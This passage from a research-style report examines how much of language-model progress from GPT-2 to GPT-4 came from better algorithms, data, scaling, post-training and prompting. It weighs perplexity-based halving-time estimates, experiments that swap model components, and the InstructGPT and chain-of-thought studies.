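Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. About 231 of the models had all the information the method needs:

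- a publication date
- the number of parameters
- the amount of training text
- a perplexity on one of three standard text collections

Two of the collections, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles. The third, the Penn Treebank, is an older collection of newspaper text. The main analysis uses at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers with many similar models don't dominate the result. This removes about 50 more models.

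The method starts from the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss is a floor plus one penalty for limited size and another for limited training. The formula doesn't include a date, so it predicts the same loss for a 2013 model and a 2023 model with equal numbers of parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues replace both numbers with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

effective parameters = *N* × *e*^(*nt*)

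effective tokens = *D* × *e*^(*dt*)

*N* and *D* are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *n* and *d* are yearly growth rates. If *d* is 0.7, effective tokens roughly double each year, so a model trained on 1 billion tokens does as well as a model from the year before trained on 2 billion.

A program searches for the growth rates and other constants that best fit the losses in the dataset. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. They tested each variant by fitting it to all but one of the models, predicting the loss of the model left out, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. It uses the same exponents and growth rates for all three text collections and omits the floor because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

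### From the fitted formula to a halving time

The fitted formula shows how quickly each penalty shrinks as models grow and as years pass. Comparing the two rates gives the value of a year's progress. The table uses the constants from the March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues.

| Penalty | Effect of size | Effect of time | One year is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited size | *N*^−0.068 | *e*^(−0.004*t*) | 1.06 times the parameters |
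| Limited training | *D*^−0.040 | *e*^(−0.036*t*) | 2.46 times the tokens |

Each figure in the last column is *e* raised to the time constant divided by the size constant. For tokens, 0.036 divided by 0.040 is 0.9, and *e*^0.9 is 2.46. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so one year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.06 × 2.46, or about 2.6. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refit the formula to many random resamples of the data and report a median of 8.4 months.

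In this example nearly all the progress comes from using text more efficiently, but the data don't reliably support that split. The intervals for both time constants include zero. When a resample gives a high value for one, it tends to give a low value for the other, so their combined effect is more certain than either alone. Anson Ho, the study's first author, says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The formula also can't separate better training text from better ways of learning from it.

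A halving time of eight months means 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 halvings a year. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, a developer could match last year's performance with about 2.8 times less compute.

### Why the published interval is wider

The preprint, which uses 95% intervals, gives a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published later in 2024 also gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The table shows the estimates behind these figures.

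| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint's headline interval comes from the preferred formula alone, while the published one pools the results of all the formulas and so also covers uncertainty about which formula is right. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data, but most of the difference comes from the pooling, since the preprint's pooled interval was already nearly as wide. The wider interval is the fairer summary because several formulas fit the data about equally well.

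Small differences in halving time compound into very large differences over several years. The last column below covers the 49 months from GPT-2's announcement to GPT-4's release.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over 49 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | 24 million-fold |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 890-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 70-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |
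| 22 months | 1.5-fold | 4.7-fold |

The fastest rate isn't believable, though the slow end of the range is harder to dismiss. At the fastest rate, methods would have improved 24 million-fold, and a developer in 2023 could have matched GPT-2 with about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a single A100 chip can do in about half a second. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the fast end of their range.

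Even the central rate is an average over 2012 to 2023 and doesn't measure the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 separately. To check whether the pace changed, Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after most of these years, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but say their data could have missed a smaller one.

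They also tried the simpler method from image recognition, picking a level of performance and tracking the least compute that reached it. In the preprint, the compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level and every 14.9 months for the level of MegatronLM, the larger model Nvidia trained later in 2019. The published version gives 11.7 months for MegatronLM and has no figure for GPT-2. Each estimate comes from only a few models, so the team doesn't rely on them.

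Extending the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. One reason is that few early researchers trained models with enough compute for later models to match them using 10,000 times less.

### How much the transformer contributed

About half of the models in the dataset (103) are transformers. Most of the others are older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process text one token at a time. To measure how much the transformer helped, Ho and colleagues added to the formula a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage.

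In the preprint this factor was 4.6%. The fitted loss falls so slowly with compute that an older network would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the published version the factor is 5.4% and the compute-equivalent gain is 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Both gains are for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI describes the gain as equal to almost two years of average progress.

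The comparison may understate the transformer's contribution. Transformers can make better use of long passages than recurrent networks, and Ho and colleagues didn't control for the length of text each model could process. The transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute, and the formula counts the resulting improvement as a gain from compute.

### Do all laboratories have equally good methods?

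The formula assumes that all models published on the same date use equally good methods, but some developers have better methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that these differences can distort the result if the quality of a developer's methods is related to the size of its training runs.

Suppose two laboratories publish models in the same year, and the one with better methods also trains on ten times as much text. Its lower loss comes partly from the methods and partly from the text, but the formula doesn't account for the difference in methods, so it attributes the whole improvement to text. It therefore overestimates the effect of extra text, which makes a year of progress appear equivalent to less extra text than it really is. If well-funded laboratories have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic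 progress is too low.

But a laboratory with much better methods may beat its rivals with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one. Large runs would then tend to use worse methods, so extra text would seem to achieve little and the formula would overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds it hard to say which effect is stronger.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year, using the real publication dates and dataset sizes from the study. The formula gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much methods differ between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

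One piece of evidence suggests the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods, the penalty for limited training falls as *D*^−0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it falls as about *D*^−0.04, which implies that extra text is far less useful. The estimated rate of progress comes from dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. In the worked example, dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.040 makes a year of progress worth 1.1 times the tokens, not 2.46.

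Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine may well be too large. The experimental exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches a floor, while the preferred formula in the historical study has no floor. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law also has no floor, and its exponents are 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens. With those exponents and the same time constants, the worked example gives a gain of about 1.5-fold per year and a halving time of 19 months. This rate is much slower than the headline rate but still within the published interval.

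The missing floor can't fully explain the low exponents, because Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added one. They suggest the exponents are low because most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range the 2020 law and the Chinchilla law have similar slopes, so they are hard to tell apart using this data.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, which Epoch AI says didn't change the numbers much. The selection problem is more serious because it affects almost any estimate that relies on models that developers chose to train.

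Whitfill suggests that researchers could solve this by running experiments that assign the methods or the compute at random, or by looking for events that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their methods. A partial solution is to estimate the effect of compute only from models that share the same methods. In their later study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues do this by comparing models of different sizes from families that share a training recipe.

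### Is the gain the same at every scale?

Like most published estimates, the formula also assumes that the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale. If some methods help large models more, part of the measured progress comes from the growth in compute. The two are hard to separate in the historical data because developers adopted new methods while scaling up their models.

Ho and colleagues tested some variants in which the scaling exponents change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale. These variants predicted the missing losses almost as well as the preferred formula, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation. The preferred formula's good fit is therefore little evidence that the gain is the same at every scale.

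Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, and they suggest that growth in compute may explain most measured algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a projection in which efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose compute grew with the historical trend. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the projected improvement was only 155-fold, with a halving about every 13 months.

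The first figure is close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues found, but the two results have different implications. A developer with a fixed amount of compute benefits fully from new methods if the gain depends only on time, but if it depends on scale, progress in algorithms would slow whenever compute stopped growing. The projection is uncertain because it extends small experiments to much larger runs.

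The historical study is also limited as evidence about GPT-4 by the scale of its models. Among those with known compute, about nine in ten used less than 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly three times GPT-2's compute. GPT-4 used about 1,900 times that threshold. The study therefore provides better evidence of how much the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell than of how much algorithmic progress contributed to GPT-4.

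### What perplexity on old text misses

Ho and colleagues used perplexity on these text collections because researchers had reported it for many years, so old and new models could be compared. But predicting Wikipedia and newspaper articles is a narrow test. A change that makes a model much better at programming or following instructions may barely affect its perplexity on these texts.

Perplexity can also show progress where there is little. In one test of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, while keeping the total amount of text the same, lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. According to Ho and colleagues, a typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so by that standard this one change equalled almost four years of progress. But some of the improvement came from training on text that resembled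 the test.

GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training text, so its score on WikiText understates its general ability. Later models that trained on Wikipedia look more efficient by comparison. Ho and colleagues expect this to affect only a few models from around GPT-2's release, but those models are at the start of the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Changes in how researchers prepare and score the text also matter. In one older network, splitting words into smaller tokens cut perplexity by about 30%. Undoing some odd formatting in WikiText-103 improved results by about 10%. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes can't explain a 10% improvement every year for a decade, and adding the number of distinct tokens to their formula hardly changed the halving time. Their argument is reasonable for the long-term trend, but a one-time change could distort an estimate for a period as short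 as four years.

Models also have lower perplexity when they can read more text at once, because the extra context makes the next word easier to guess. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. They regard longer context as partly an algorithmic achievement, since new methods made it practical. But longer context can lower perplexity without the model learning more from each unit of training compute.

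Even a fair comparison of perplexity wouldn't establish how much general ability improved. Equal perplexity is a good indicator of equal ability only when models were trained on the same data, and developers changed their training data repeatedly between 2012 and 2023.

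## Which changes in method and data produced the efficiency gains?

The historical record suggests that developers needed far less compute for a given performance in 2023 than in 2012, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible. Several teams have tried to find out by training small models with and without particular changes. Their results suggest that the switch from the LSTM to the transformer produced most of the gain in predicting text, and that this gain grew with larger training runs. The switch came before GPT-2, which was already a transformer. After 2019, better data seems to have contributed more than better methods, at least in small models on exam-style tests.

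### What developers changed

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores a running summary of it in a fixed set of numbers. A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on any earlier token, so chips can process all the tokens in a training passage at once. However, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length.

Between 2017 and 2023 developers also replaced several smaller parts of the training recipe:

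- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that pass between layers so that they stay in a workable range. Developers moved this step from after each block of the network to before it, and switched from LayerNorm to a simpler version, RMSNorm.
- **Position encodings** mark where each token stands, because attention alone ignores word order. The first transformers added a fixed pattern of waves to each token's numbers. Rotary encodings instead rotate those numbers by an angle that depends on position, so a comparison of two tokens reflects the distance between them.
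- **Activation functions** are the simple curves that each layer applies to its numbers. SwiGLU replaced GeLU in many models.
- **Optimisers** changed too. The older SGD uses one step size for every parameter, while Adam and its variant AdamW adapt the step to each one.

Three larger changes were mixture-of-experts layers, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text, and cleaner data.

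### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is weak performance, equivalent to guessing at random among 200 equally likely tokens, but it was the lowest loss that every version reached.

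| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Combining the changes produced a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

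The proposed explanation for the difference is that swapping one part of a well-matched system can exaggerate how much that part contributed. For example, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. The size of the effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

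Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76. The historical estimate they wanted to explain is 22,000, about 290 times as large.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, which are changes whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the size of the training run. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. For each type they fitted a power law:

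loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^−α

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The small difference between these exponents implies a large difference in compute. Halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 2,400 times as much for the retro transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM. Each halving therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 13 times larger. The table applies the published constants to larger and larger runs.

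| Retro transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

Only the first row lies fully within the range of the experiments. The retro and modern transformers have almost the same exponent, so the smaller changes to the transformer shift the curve without making it much steeper. The slope also differed little between SGD and AdamW in a separate experiment.

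### A reconstructed gain of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treat as the frontier of compute in 2023. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much, so their total fits a typical large model of that year better than it fits GPT-4.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer balanced by the 2020 scaling law | 352 | 72% |
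| Rebalancing by the Chinchilla law | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on this scale. In this reconstruction, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the historical estimate. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing rather than measuring it in training runs. They used the Chinchilla formula to compare the best split of compute between model size and data with the split that the 2020 scaling law recommends. By the same formula, the gain is only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 11-fold at GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's actual split was less extreme than the 2020 law recommends, so its estimated efficiency loss is a factor of about 3.

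These figures also rely on the published Chinchilla constants, which later turned out to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7 to about 2.4, and the figure for GPT-3's actual split falls to 1.7. The total of 3,360 would hardly change, because Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with well-balanced transformers and used the formula only to divide the gain between rebalancing and the transformer. A smaller figure for rebalancing therefore means a larger one for the transformer.

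### The measured rate depends on the reference model

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a study can measure algorithmic progress even though the algorithms haven't changed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made the transformers larger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, a study that used LSTMs as its reference would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018.

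Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, in which every parameter handles every token. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know how much methods will improve next year needs a current model as the reference, because progress measured against an old one may come entirely from larger training runs.

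Small developers also gained less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

Some economists have accepted this point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic quality *A* times training compute *T*, as refuted. As an extreme alternative it considers:

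capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. If developers stopped increasing compute, progress in algorithms would eventually have no effect.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The largest weakness is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Over that distance, a small error in the slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they fixed the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value and changed only the slope from there, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

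The first range is more believable, because the second also changes the predicted losses at scales the team measured. But even the first range includes the historical estimate of 22,000, so the remaining factor of 6.5 may not need a separate explanation. In every version of the test, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

The slopes could also be wrong because of how the team trained the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The team tried some alternatives, but LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one, and so did an LSTM with dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the other hand, all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which may hide part of the transformer's advantage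 on longer text.

The total includes no gain from better data. Multiplying it by the team's rough factors of 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenisation would give about 16,000, close to the historical figure. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the historical figure is very uncertain, and Whitfill argues that its yearly rate could be several times too high.

Mixture of experts may also have a larger effect than the factor of 2 in the reconstruction. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, reports a more than sevenfold gain for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Forethought cites this result as evidence that the gain from mixture of experts also depends on scale. But the design in the paper is more recent than 2023, so the larger figure may not apply to the models Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain.

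Finally, the LSTM comparison comes from one research group, and its total has changed. An earlier version gave 6,930, as the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still does. Among studies by other groups, one of speech models in 2021 also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but one of translation in 2022 found little difference between transformers and hybrids of the two designs.

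### Estimates from the original papers

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes changes that need large amounts of compute from changes that help at any scale. Most of its estimates come from the papers that introduced each change.

| Change | Sanderson and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
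| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | about 2 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | 1.44 |
| LayerNorm | 1.67 | not tested |

Their range for the transformer comes from the 2017 translation experiments that introduced it. A small transformer matched the best rival system with 23 times less compute, and a larger one matched a different rival with 52 times less. Because the rivals were different, this is only weak evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues would predict gains of roughly 90 and 175 times at those two scales, so their slopes may overstate the advantage, at least for translation.

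Gundlach and colleagues found that researchers who propose a change usually report larger gains than those who test it later. The upper estimate for mixture of experts is especially doubtful because it comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three changes they had classed as independent of compute (LayerNorm, rotary encoding and a faster way of computing attention) together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. Two forms of attention that need less computation, which they had classed as dependent on compute, made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results make it doubtful that the first three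 changes help equally at every scale.

In these tests the gains did roughly multiply. In the smaller model, the product of the three separate gains is 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.5. This is possibly because Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues put old parts into a new one.

### The case that most of the gain is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people wrongly credit algorithms with improvements that came from training text. For example, the open model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2, an older open model, but performs far better. He attributes the difference to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people test.

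Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or labelled by people, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the design or the data makes more difference.

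In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections ranged from a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked web pages to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful text from a much larger crawl. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

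Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7. Measured together, they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. As in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the joint gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is about 44.

This result supports Millidge, but it doesn't contradict the reconstruction, because every recipe tested already used a transformer. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the 2019 data, probably because the benchmarks hardly covered those subjects. Patel and Han add that many changes to the recipe mainly keep large training runs stable, so they would bring little benefit in small ones.

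A training contest gives a higher estimate for methods alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as fast as they can. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by one of Gundlach's team, calculates that efficiency at this size improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The contest figures imply a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.9-fold in the team's experiments. Some of the contest's tricks may work only for small models or for the contest's loss target.

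### Filtering, repetition and scale

The value of cleaner data depends on how much compute a developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best on all of the unfiltered text.

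Filtering removes some useful information along with the junk. It helps small models more than large ones, which can learn from the useful information despite the junk. In one test, even documents with their words in random order improved larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a raw crawl of 240 trillion tokens could work better than training on a filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 50,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, so filtering could still have helped GPT-4. But Patel and Han measured their factor of 12 in tiny models, and it may be too high for large ones. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, seems to grow with scale.

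Some of the apparent gain from data also comes from using it better. Karpathy's later copy of GPT-2 matched the original's score on HellaSwag after processing fewer than 30 billion tokens. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion, as Karpathy says, the saving is more than threefold. The new text was of higher quality, but OpenAI had also run a small dataset through the model many times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* guesses that quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4 for the same amount of text. The hardware evidence suggests that the original GPT-2 processed about four times as many tokens as Karpathy says, which would increase the saving but wouldn't show how much of it came from quality.

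The transformer and better data may account for gains on different measures. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on perplexity, while Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark results and practical uses more than perplexity. The reconstruction can therefore be roughly right about perplexity even if Millidge is right about exams.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

The largest savings from data come from using one model to train another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the text, because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. Developers can also have a strong model write synthetic text, such as exercises with solutions, and train a smaller model on it. Millidge cites Microsoft's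 Phi models as evidence of how much a model of fixed size can improve with better data.

Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. It kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. By the usual count, that is a more than 30-fold efficiency gain. But someone had to train BERT first, and including that compute raises the total for the first student to 103% of BERT's. If the developer trained ten such students, the average per student would be 13%, and with a hundred it would be 4%.

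Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation saves compute overall, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, ordinary training always caught up with enough data or compute, and the compute needed to catch up rose with the student's size. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher made the student worse.

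Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on whose savings are being measured. A company that already has a large model can produce a good small one with little additional compute, and an outsider with access to the large model's outputs may be able to do the same. For the field as a whole, the saving is smaller because part of the compute went into training the teacher instead of the student. Synthetic text raises the same problem, since estimates rarely include the compute used to train the model that wrote the text and to generate the text itself.

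Distillation probably isn't the main reason estimates of past progress are so high. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress.

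## How much did post-training and prompting add?

OpenAI only pre-trained GPT-2, but it also tuned GPT-4 on human feedback. By 2023 users had also learned to ask models for step-by-step reasoning and to connect them to other software. These methods took little training compute, and how much they added depends on how capability is measured. They made models much easier to use and better at some multi-step tasks, but human feedback hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams.

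### How OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may respond to a request with more requests. OpenAI asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, and GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. A tuned version wrote the story, although OpenAI chose the prompt to show the contrast.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the tuning OpenAI carried out with about 40 contractors to produce the InstructGPT models. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in the same three steps.

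1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the others themselves. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. The team used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*.
3. The tuned GPT-3 generated answers to 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The training program then adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

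The reward model turns two scores into a prediction about people:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that the capability index uses. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that contractors will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' actual choices as well as possible.

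In the third step, a model can drift towards strange, poor answers that still score well, so the team added a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first step. Feedback training also lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests. The team mixed in ordinary pre-training text, which reversed most of the drop. The tuning took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

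### Preference and ability

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, so a good prompt could supply part of the benefit without further training. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

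These results don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. Contractors judged responses to everyday requests, almost half of which asked for a piece of writing. A model that ignores such a request will usually lose to one that attempts it, whatever else it can do. The training also directly targeted the kind of preference that the test measured, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

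The improvement went beyond style. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the tuning also introduced faults. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed unpredictable factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told contractors to reward humility.

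OpenAI tested ability more directly by giving the same multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4 before and after post-training. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. GPT-4's score on the quantitative GRE rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while its score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI left out written answers because its method of testing them probably favours a model that follows instructions.

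Multiple-choice exams are also a poor test of whether a model can carry out a long task. According to Situational Awareness, GPT-4's success rate on a set of METR's tasks that require a model to act on its own was 5% with the pre-trained model and 20% with the version OpenAI released. It later rose to nearly 40% with further post-training, tools and better supporting software. Post-training therefore seems to have greatly improved GPT-4's ability to carry out tasks, though it added little to its exam performance.

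### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Each token a model writes is added to its input, so it can use the 3 in the next step.

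Eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM-8K, a grade-school mathematics test. Scores on one-step problems rose very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gain. Having the model write a row of dots before answering gave it more computation but didn't improve its results. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from the examples helping the model recall relevant facts.

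Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, so it probably wouldn't have benefited. The gain therefore required a larger model as well as the new prompt.

### Tools and scaffolding

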